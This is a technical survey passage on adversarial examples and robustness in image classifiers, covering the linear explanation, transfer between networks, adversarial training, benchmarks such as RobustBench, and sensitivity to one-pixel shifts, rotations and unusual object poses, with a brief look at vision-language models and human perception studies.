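Before this paper, researchers had suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they are extremely nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse. Take a classifier with one layer, in which the logit of a class is a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of the pixel values. For the altered image the logit is

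$$w\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\eta.$$

If no value may change by more than ε, the logit rises most when each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Every term in $w\cdot\eta$ is then positive, and the rise is $\varepsilon mn$, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel colour image, an assumed average weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 to each value, the logit rises by

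$$\frac{1}{255}\times0.01\times150{,}528\approx5.9.$$

Suppose that the logit of "panda" is 3 higher than that of "gibbon", which gives "panda" a probability of 95% if only these two classes matter. Raising the logit of "gibbon" by 5.9 puts it 2.9 ahead and gives "gibbon" a probability of about 95%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each value goes up or down at random, the standard deviation of the change in the logit is $0.01\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 0.015. The deliberate perturbation changes the logit by nearly 400 times as much, although it doesn't change any single pixel value by more.

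Over a short distance, the loss of a deep CNN can behave much like a single weighted sum, with the gradient in place of *w*. A typical network replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it consists of linear pieces. Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε step by step for a handwritten 4 and plotted the ten logits of a digit classifier. The logits followed nearly straight lines over long stretches, and the wrong answer was stable across a wide range of ε.

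They also tested radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose response weakens as an input gets further from a stored pattern. These networks misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but their average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. This supports the linear explanation. RBF networks are hardly a solution, however, because they generalise poorly and the deeper versions tested were difficult to train.

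### Limits of the linear explanation

The rise of 5.9 depends on the assumed weights, and with an average of 0.001 it would be 0.59. The problem comes from the total size of the weights compared with the normal gaps between logits, not from a large number of pixels alone. Suppose an engineer replaces every pixel with four identical ones and divides each weight by four. The classifier gives the same answers as before, and the possible rise $\varepsilon mn$ is unchanged because *n* is four times as large and *m* is a quarter as large. The linear argument shows what happens when the total size of the weights is too large, but it does not explain why training makes it so.

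Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network could also avoid the problem in principle. With enough units, it can represent a function that stays almost constant around each training photograph and still separates the classes. They add that ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function.

Depth may contribute in a way that a single weighted sum does not capture. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers can magnify a change in its input. The factors were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, so a change could grow by a factor of up to about 790,000 across all eight, leaving aside the normalisation layers. This is an upper limit, and real changes may grow far less. The large product therefore does not prove that a harmful perturbation exists, although a small one would guarantee stability.

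### Perturbations that fool other networks

A perturbation computed for one network can often fool another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues divided MNIST's 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. C had the same design as A, while B had layers of different sizes. They then perturbed test digits to fool A and gave them to all three networks. The table shows how often each network misclassified the perturbed digits.

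| Change to the digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbation, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest version of the perturbation hardly affected network C, which had been trained on different digits. When enlarged by roughly 60%, it caused errors on 43% of the digits, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Perturbations can therefore transfer between networks, but how well they transfer depends on their size and on how much the networks have in common.

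Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial images might form rare pockets scattered finely among ordinary ones. That makes transfer hard to explain, since two networks would need pockets in the same places. In the linear account, a perturbation only has to point roughly in the right direction. Networks trained on similar data learn similar weights, so a direction that fools one is likely to fool another. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found further evidence for common directions. A single, barely visible pattern changed a network's answer on most natural photographs and also worked on other networks.

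Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether networks make the same mistakes because they resemble a simple linear classifier. They perturbed digits to fool a deep network, then gave the same digits to a one-layer classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The deep network and an RBF network agreed on 54.3% of their shared errors. The team acknowledges that linearity does not explain all the shared mistakes.

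Combining several networks gives little protection because perturbations transfer between them. Twelve digit classifiers that voted together still misclassified 87.9% of images perturbed to fool only one of them. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites transfer between different architectures and between networks trained on different datasets.

### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

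Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They suggested that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that networks learn them because training rewards anything predictive. A perturbation replaces the patterns of one class with those of another.

To make this precise, let *y* be +1 for one class and −1 for another, and let a feature *f* be any number computed from the image. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this holds even after the worst permitted change δ:

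$$\mathbb E\bigl[y\,f(x)\bigr]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\Bigl[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]>0$$

As an invented example, suppose a feature adds up 100,000 pixel values with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other. This requires an average shift of only 0.002 per pixel value, half a brightness step, which nobody would see. The feature is useful for telling the classes apart, but it is not robust, because changing each pixel value by up to one step can move the sum by 3.9, enough to turn 2 into −1.9.

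Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by making a training set whose labels looked wrong. They perturbed each training photograph until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck", though it still looked like a frog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs. It classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

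In a second version, they gave all photographs of one class the label of the next class on the list. A network that learned from the visible objects would then give every frog in the test the same wrong label, but accuracy was still about 44%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new classes. This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same patterns.

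The online journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. Gabriel Goh found that some robust features had leaked into the random version of the experiment through the perturbations, though this objection applied much less to the second version. Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial images are just bugs. He constructed perturbations that fooled a network but did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on the relabelled images learned nothing useful about the real classes. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from unperturbed pictures labelled with another network's mistakes, which suggests that the original experiment is one case of a wider effect, in which a network's errors contain information about what it has learned.

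In their response, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial image can exist. Their experiment is strong evidence that predictive but fragile patterns exist and that networks use them, but it does not show that these patterns explain every successful perturbation.

The patterns may also be more meaningful to people than they first seemed. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that different networks produced for the same image. Averaging reduced the noise specific to each network and revealed recognisable shapes, including a frog. The paper does not rule out other causes of the networks' errors. Whether perturbations also influence human viewers is a separate question that needs experiments with people.

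### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the most common defence, trains a network on perturbed images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each ordinary image with the loss on its perturbed version. With this training, a network's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and from 0.94% to 0.84% on unaltered digits. When the network misclassified a perturbed digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

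Training with random noise did not have this effect. Two networks trained with noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the perturbed digits. As the calculation above shows, random changes mostly cancel, so these networks rarely trained on changes in the directions that cause errors.

Researchers now usually describe adversarial training as two nested problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write it as

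$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Bigr].$$

The inner part searches for the change δ, within the limit γ, that maximizes the loss *L* on an image. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average of this worst loss over the training images. After each adjustment, the old perturbations may no longer be the worst, so the program must compute new ones.

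Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates a solution by taking several small steps that raise the loss. If a step leaves the permitted range, the program moves the image back to the nearest point inside it. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made PGD a standard part of adversarial training in 2018. Each step requires another pass through the network, so training with three steps takes roughly four times as much computation.

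With a linear classifier and two classes, the inner problem does have an exact answer. If the correct class leads by *d*, the worst change reduces the lead by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, written $\|w\|_1$. Training then minimises

$$\ln\bigl(1+e^{-(d-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\bigr).$$

The faint pattern in the invented example adds 2 to the lead but allows a perturbation to subtract 3.9. Ordinary training would use the pattern, while adversarial training would give it less weight or none. This helps protect the network against the perturbation but can reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, where the pattern was good evidence.

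Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 models, with and without convolution. Adversarial training usually made networks more reliable under random perturbations as well as worst-case ones. Methods designed for random perturbations kept higher accuracy on unaltered images but gave less protection against worst-case perturbations. Adversarial training also had a larger gap between performance on training images and on new ones, so part of the robustness measured in training does not carry over.

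### Why defences face a standard attack

A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attack may change each image within a stated limit. Robust accuracy is difficult to measure because an attack may fail only because it was weak. Some defences distort the gradients that many attacks depend on, which is called gradient masking. These attacks then search in the wrong direction and miss harmful perturbations within the limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automatic check for gradient masking, which detected it in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it.

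Researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to compare defences fairly. Some of the attacks use the network's gradients and others use only its outputs. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains that AutoAttack has no parameters for the user to set, so the inventors of a defence cannot weaken the test by choosing poor values.

RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust networks, showed the need for this in its CIFAR-10 leaderboard in late 2020. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Four published defences had clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, but robust accuracies of only 0% to 1.35%.

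Testing with a standard attack can still overestimate robustness, since a stronger attack may find perturbations that it missed. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list an adversarially trained ResNet-101 with an accuracy of 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper that accompanies the leaderboard, invites tests with attacks adapted to a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate.

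### The cost in accuracy

On the same CIFAR-10 test, Madry and colleagues' 2018 network had a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The leading network in late 2020 reached 65.87%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust network on the leaderboard in July 2026, which had a clean accuracy of 93.6%. This network is a WideResNet, a ResNet with more feature maps in each layer, so convolutional networks can become much more robust. Attacks within the limit still changed about 18 of every 100 answers from right to wrong.

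Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of RobustBench's networks with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design:

| Test and limit | Networks | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

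The loss of accuracy was greatest on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. For many of the CIFAR networks, Bunzel had to use the accuracy figure of a related design because nobody had published one for the exact design. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points. All 30 ImageNet networks had exact matches.

The ImageNet comparison has a different problem. For designs in a widely used software library, Bunzel used the accuracy from the original training recipe instead of the newer, better one. Retraining ResNet-50 showed that a modern recipe can add several points of accuracy without changing the design. The comparison may therefore understate how much accuracy a robust network trained with modern methods loses, because its ordinary counterpart had older training. This mismatch could explain why one robust ImageNet network scored 0.39 points higher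 than its counterpart.

Researchers disagree about whether robust networks must lose some accuracy on clean images. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, in which robustness and accuracy conflict even with the best possible training, and later work that claims to reconcile them. The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. Better designs and training have clearly reduced the shortfall, but this does not settle whether it can be eliminated.

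Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed. When Bunzel examined it in 2026, the newest network dated from 2024. Researchers may have found few improvements since then, or they may have stopped submitting networks to the benchmark.

### Convolutional networks and transformers under attack

Swin-L, a larger version of the transformer Swin-B, leads Bunzel's comparison on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%. Reznik and colleagues list two CNNs and two transformers tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to 4/255. All four had adversarial training with three PGD steps.

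| Network | Type | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L have almost the same number of weights and differ by 2.2 points in robust accuracy, or 22 photographs. In a sample of this size, that is weak evidence that transformers have an advantage. ConvNeXt-L also beat the smaller transformer, ViT-B/16, by more than ten points. ResNet-101 came last, but it was the smallest network and had a shorter training schedule with less varied images than the other three. Size and training could therefore account for most of the differences in the table, and the two types of network are similarly vulnerable when large and trained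 in the same way.

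## Objects shifted by a pixel or turned to an unusual angle

Ordinary movement can change a CNN's answer, even without a computed adversarial perturbation. If a camera turns very slightly, everything in the picture moves by a pixel, a difference people cannot see. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that one-pixel shifts changed the top answer for between 5% and about 30% of photographs, depending on the network and on how they prepared the pictures. This is unexpected because CNNs seem well suited to ignoring such shifts. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, so the response in a feature map moves along with the object, and ResNet-50 ends by averaging each map over all positions.

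### Subsampling and the sampling theorem

The trouble starts in the layers that shrink the feature maps. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example, a row of eight values that max pooling reduces to four by keeping the larger value of each pair. Here the row moves to the left, and values that leave at one end return at the other:

| Position of the row | Values | After pooling | Average |
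|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Moved one place | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Moved two places | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |

When the input shifts by one place, the pooled row is not a shifted copy of the original. Its average doubles, so averaging at the end of the network cannot undo the change. A shift of two places brings back the original pattern because the stride is 2. ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its feature maps five times, from 224 to 7, so even without border effects, its design guarantees the same output only for shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels in each direction, which is one in 1,024 shifts.

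Max pooling combines two steps. The first takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair and is equivariant to shifts. Here it gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second, subsampling, keeps every other value. According to the sampling theorem of Shannon and Nyquist, samples capture a signal fully only if there are more than two per cycle of its fastest oscillation. This row has an average of 0.75, a slow oscillation that repeats every four places and a fast one that alternates between −0.25 and 0.25. Subsampling takes only one sample per cycle of the fast oscillation, so depending on where the row starts, it picks up either −0.25 every time or 0.25 every time. The average becomes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 or 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. This is aliasing, the same effect that makes wheels appear to turn backwards in films.

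Azulay and Weiss prove that the final average would be safe if every feature map obeyed the theorem. Let *r*(*x*) be the response at position *x*, and $x_i$ the positions that subsampling keeps. If the kept values determine all the others through an interpolation curve *B*, then

$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i),$$

where *K* is a constant. A shift does not change the sum on the left, so it cannot change the sum over the kept values either.

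A CNN trained on CIFAR-10 without any subsampling gave the same answers when the images were shifted. It was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling, at roughly 80%. Convolution itself therefore does not cause the sensitivity to shifts. But a network for larger photographs would need far more computation without subsampling.

### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained CNNs on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square from each photograph, resized it to the network's input size, then moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it in a larger black frame and moved it by one pixel. They also tried filling the frame with colours from the edge of the picture, and enlarging the small picture by one pixel instead of moving it. The table gives the share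 of photographs for which the network's top answer changed, for networks from two software libraries.

| Network | Moved crop | Small picture moved in a black frame |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

Unlike an adversarial attack, this test did not search for the most harmful change. Some of the flips could still be trivial if two classes had almost equal scores, so the researchers also measured how much the probability of the top class changed. For the Keras ResNet-50 in the black frame, the average change was 9.3 percentage points, which means near-ties do not explain the whole effect.

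The rate of about 30% applies to small pictures placed in a frame, a kind of image the networks had rarely or never seen in training. When the picture was close to the normal input size, the rate fell to about 10%. The results from moved crops are a better guide to how the networks handle ordinary photographs.

The effect also grew in later layers. When the researchers trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the answers based on early layers and a larger share of those based on later ones. *SEIS* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In ResNet-101, its equivariance score fell from 0.94 to 0.51 over the depth of the network.

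### Photographers' habits

Standard training uses random crops, so a network is as likely to receive a photograph as the same photograph shifted by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches the network to ignore such shifts only for pictures like those in the training set, because the loss doesn't reward stability on other pictures.

ImageNet's photographs are also less varied than one might expect from such a large collection. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, show the dog's face close up and in the middle. Photographers choose where to stand and what to centre, and cropping their pictures can't add views they didn't capture.

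To test this explanation, the researchers measured how typical each test photograph was by how closely it resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, according to ResNet-50's features. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with ordinary crops. The results of an experiment on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Training on shrunken, shifted pictures made a network more stable mainly on such pictures, and training on enlarged crops helped mainly with enlarged crops.

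### Blurring before subsampling

Engineers normally prevent aliasing by blurring a signal before they sample it. Zhang built this step into CNNs. His version of max pooling takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, as before, and then blurs the result. In the simplest useful version, each value becomes a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. The layer then drops every other value. The two positions of the example row now give 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The outputs still differ, but both average 0.75 because the blur cancels the fast oscillation.

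With a slightly wider blur, the share of ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 labelled the same way at two random positions rose from 89.2% to 91.3%. Doubling the number of layers without blurring raised that share by only 0.6 points. Although blurring removes detail, accuracy also improved from 76.2% to 77.0%, and the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.4% to 73.4%. These are useful gains for a small design change, but about four-fifths of the disagreements between positions remained.

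Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found that shifts still changed the answer for about 15% of small pictures in a frame and up to 20% of untypical photographs. One reason is that CNNs replace negative results with zero, which can bring back fast oscillations after the blur. In an example adapted from theirs, a row is all zeros except for a single 1. Blurring with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every other value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the 1 and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the next. Both sum to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 and replaces negative results with zero, the first row becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. Whether a shift matters therefore depends on the weights learned in training. Another reason is that Zhang left the first strided convolution of ResNet-50 without a blur to save computation. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and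 Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) proves that some normalisation layers, which rescale feature maps, can also break equivariance.

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) avoids the problem without blurring. The layer compares the possible sets of values and keeps the one with the largest overall size, rather than always keeping, say, the values in odd places. In the example row, the choice is between 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, and the layer keeps the second wherever the row starts. This gives perfect invariance to circular shifts, in which the pixels that leave on one side return on the other. The guarantee doesn't cover the movement of a real camera, because one column of the scene disappears and a new one enters.

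### Newer networks under realistic shifts

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested newer networks with such realistic shifts. They cropped 256 by 256 pixel photographs to 224 by 224 and moved the crop. They used 1,000 photographs in which every crop contained the whole object. The first two columns below give the share of photographs whose label changed when the crop moved by one pixel, first for a random move and then for the most harmful one. The third column allows moves of up to nine pixels. The last column is for image search. It gives the share of photographs for which some one-pixel move changed the most similar picture the network found among 1,300 others of the same class.

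| Network | Label, random 1 pixel | Label, worst 1 pixel | Label, worst up to 9 pixels | Most similar picture, worst 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.9% | 10.2% | 24.8% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% | 10.2% |

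Shifman and Weiss report in their paper's summary that a one-pixel shift can significantly change a network's representation of about 40% of the images. This figure refers to the last column, which is a demanding test because several of the 1,300 pictures of golf balls may be almost equally similar to a given one, so a tiny change can alter which comes first. A changed label is a more serious fault, but a random one-pixel shift caused this in only 2% to 6% of cases for the networks without special protection.

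The fault has become smaller in the best networks but has not disappeared. ConvNeXt-L, a CNN trained on ImageNet alone, was slightly more stable than DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a far larger collection. This degree of stability therefore doesn't require a very large training set, and such a set isn't enough to remove the fault. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, did no better than the old ResNet-50, but this comparison is less certain because the team measured OpenCLIP's accuracy with a different kind of classifier.

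Transformers also use a form of subsampling. A ViT with 16-pixel patches takes one sample every 16 pixels, and moving the object changes where the patch borders cut through it. Shifman and Weiss attribute the regular ups and downs in DINOv2's confidence to its patches.

AFC, a ConvNeXt redesigned to prevent aliasing, was the most stable network in the table, but its advantage over ConvNeXt-L was small for nine-pixel shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies the same idea to transformers. Its network gave the same answer about 99% of the time under circular shifts, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel, and was more stable than similar networks under realistic shifts. The extra layers require more computation.

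Shifman and Weiss propose a simpler method that leaves the network unchanged. A program scores every possible smaller crop of the picture with a fixed formula and gives the network only the crop with the highest score. Two pictures that differ by a one-pixel shift have nearly all their crops in common, so the same crop usually wins and the network receives identical pixels. The formula need not find the object. Even a random filter works, as long as it always gives the same crop the same score. If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere, an attacker who can shift a picture of width *n* by up to Δ pixels fails with a probability of at least

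$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where *k* is the width of the crop. With *n* = 256, *k* = 150 and Δ = 1, this is (105/109)², or 93%. For DINOv2, the method reduced label changes under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. It helps less with larger shifts, because the pictures then share fewer crops.

### Small rotations

Convolution does not follow rotations as it follows shifts, so a network has to learn from its training images how objects look when tilted.

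In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated ImageNet photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 24 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width. They first tested each photograph with one random combination of rotation and shift. They then tested it with a grid of 775 combinations and counted it as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after different kinds of training.

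| Training | Unaltered | Random combination | All 775 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| With the worst of ten rotations and shifts | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

The random combinations are closer to ordinary use, and they lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 13 points. Random rotations alone lowered it to 67.9%, and random shifts alone to 73.2%.

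Rotating a square picture cuts off its corners and leaves black areas, either of which could cause errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained a network on photographs placed in a larger black frame, so that nothing was lost. Its accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 46.6% under random combinations of rotations and shifts, so lost content cannot explain that drop. But networks trained with black areas also became less accurate when reflected pixels filled those areas instead, so part of the damage comes from how the experimenters fill the gaps.

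Training on random rotations and shifts hardly improved accuracy on the full grid and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points. Trying ten random combinations for each training image and training on the one with the highest loss worked much better. This is a form of adversarial training that uses rotations and shifts instead of pixel changes. When this was combined with a majority vote over the network's predictions for several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each test picture, accuracy on the full grid reached 56%.

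Ordinary adversarial training protects a network against pixel changes but not against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way got only 6.0% of the pictures right at every rotation and shift, against 2.8% for a standard network. On handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network got 1.2% right, against 26.0% for the standard one. The usual gradient-based attacks also underestimate this weakness. They lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to 63.1%, whereas trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift lowered it to 47.8%. The loss rises and falls so often as a picture turns that a gradient search gets stuck.

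### Familiar objects in strange poses

Turning an object, unlike rotating a photograph of it, can reveal its roof or underside. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) studied how such turns affect classification, using detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. A program placed each object in random poses on a plain background, and the CNN Inception-v3 classified the images. It classified the typical object correctly in only 3.09% of poses, which is the source of the often-quoted 97% error rate.

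That figure is a median over the 30 objects, and the poses go well beyond how people normally see a bus. The program chose all three rotation angles from the full circle, so most objects were tilted, on their side or upside down. It also placed them anywhere in the camera's view and at a wide range of distances. Most correct answers came from poses close to the camera, which suggests that many failures involved small, distant objects. Inception-v3 was right 83.2% of the time when the objects were upright and at three closer distances, so the artificial images were not the main cause of the errors.

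Alcorn and colleagues did not measure how many of the random poses people could recognise, and they consider naming an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. The 97% figure therefore does not measure a gap between the network and people. The gap is clearer for poses such as an overturned school bus, which people recognise easily. The network also misclassified real photographs of such poses that the team found on the Internet.

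Smaller turns could also cause an error. The team started from poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changed one angle or position at a time. The smallest change that produced an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees for a rotation and 2 pixels for a sideways movement. But the starting poses came from the 3% or so of random poses that the network classified correctly. Many of these may already have been close to an error, so an upright bus seen from the front could well tolerate larger changes.

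AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. AlexNet's rate is little evidence that these errors transfer between networks as adversarial perturbations do, because it also misclassified about 99.7% of random poses. The wrong labels are stronger evidence, since ResNet-50 gave the same one as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 classes.

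The training photographs probably explain much of the failure, since people rarely photograph a fire truck from below. Ball-shaped objects, which look similar from every side, caused far fewer errors. When the team added random poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training, its error rate on those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned what those 30 particular objects look like from different angles. The experiment was too small to show whether training on thousands of different objects would teach it more about buses or trucks in general.

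### Vision-language models

Small movements can also change the answers of models that respond to questions about pictures. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) shifted, rescaled and slightly transformed pictures without changing the correct answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed after shifts of only a few pixels. The study also reworded and translated the questions, and reports that a substantial share of answers changed under at least one alteration. Because that share inevitably grows as more alterations are tried, it does not measure the effect of a single shift. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested.

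*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that rotating a picture changed the models' answers more often than any other movement it tested, and more often than rescaling the picture or pasting text over it. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answers about as often as one with 2 billion, and more often for several alterations, even though both were accurate on the original pictures.

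## Images on which attack-resistant networks disagree

Adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable when the pixel values of a photograph change slightly. People's answers are stable too, but two stable observers can still place the boundary between two categories differently. Experiments from 2018 to 2023 found some similarities between people and networks. Reznik and colleagues then tested robust classifiers on pictures designed to make them disagree. Even robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another.

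### Perturbed photographs seen for a moment

Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations that transfer between networks also affect people. They gave ten CNNs an added stage that blurs a picture away from its centre, as the eye does, and computed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is visible and at least four times the usual limit. The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then noise patterns, and chose between two names, such as "cat" and "dog".

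Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on perturbed photographs than on unaltered ones. To check whether the perturbations were simply spoiling the picture, the team also added the same patterns upside down. Of the 35 people, 22 were still less accurate with the upright patterns than with the upside-down ones. The effect was small, however: Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, put the loss of accuracy at less than 10%, whereas two CNNs that were not used to create the perturbations got only 6% to 17% of the perturbed photographs right.

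In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, people saw an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the intended animal more than half the time, which a loss of picture quality alone would not explain. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later study by an overlapping team, also found that such perturbations influence people.

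### Guessing a network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a network had given an image. In their first experiment, people saw 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet, each with AlexNet's label and a random alternative. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

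Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance when all 48 labels were on the screen. Dujmović and colleagues point out that guessing gives an average of one match in 48, so two matches were enough to count as agreement, and half of the people with exactly one match were counted too. About 45% of people guessing at random would therefore count as agreeing with the network. The average agreement was 10.1%, compared with 2.1% for guessing.

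How often people agree with a network also depends on the wrong answers they can choose from. For a pattern with a bright orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano", Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, since pictures of these can contain a similar curve. For ten patterns with such alternatives, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. People had apparently used colours and curves that fit several classes, and rarely found anything that singled out the network's answer. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda.

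### Perturbations computed from robust networks

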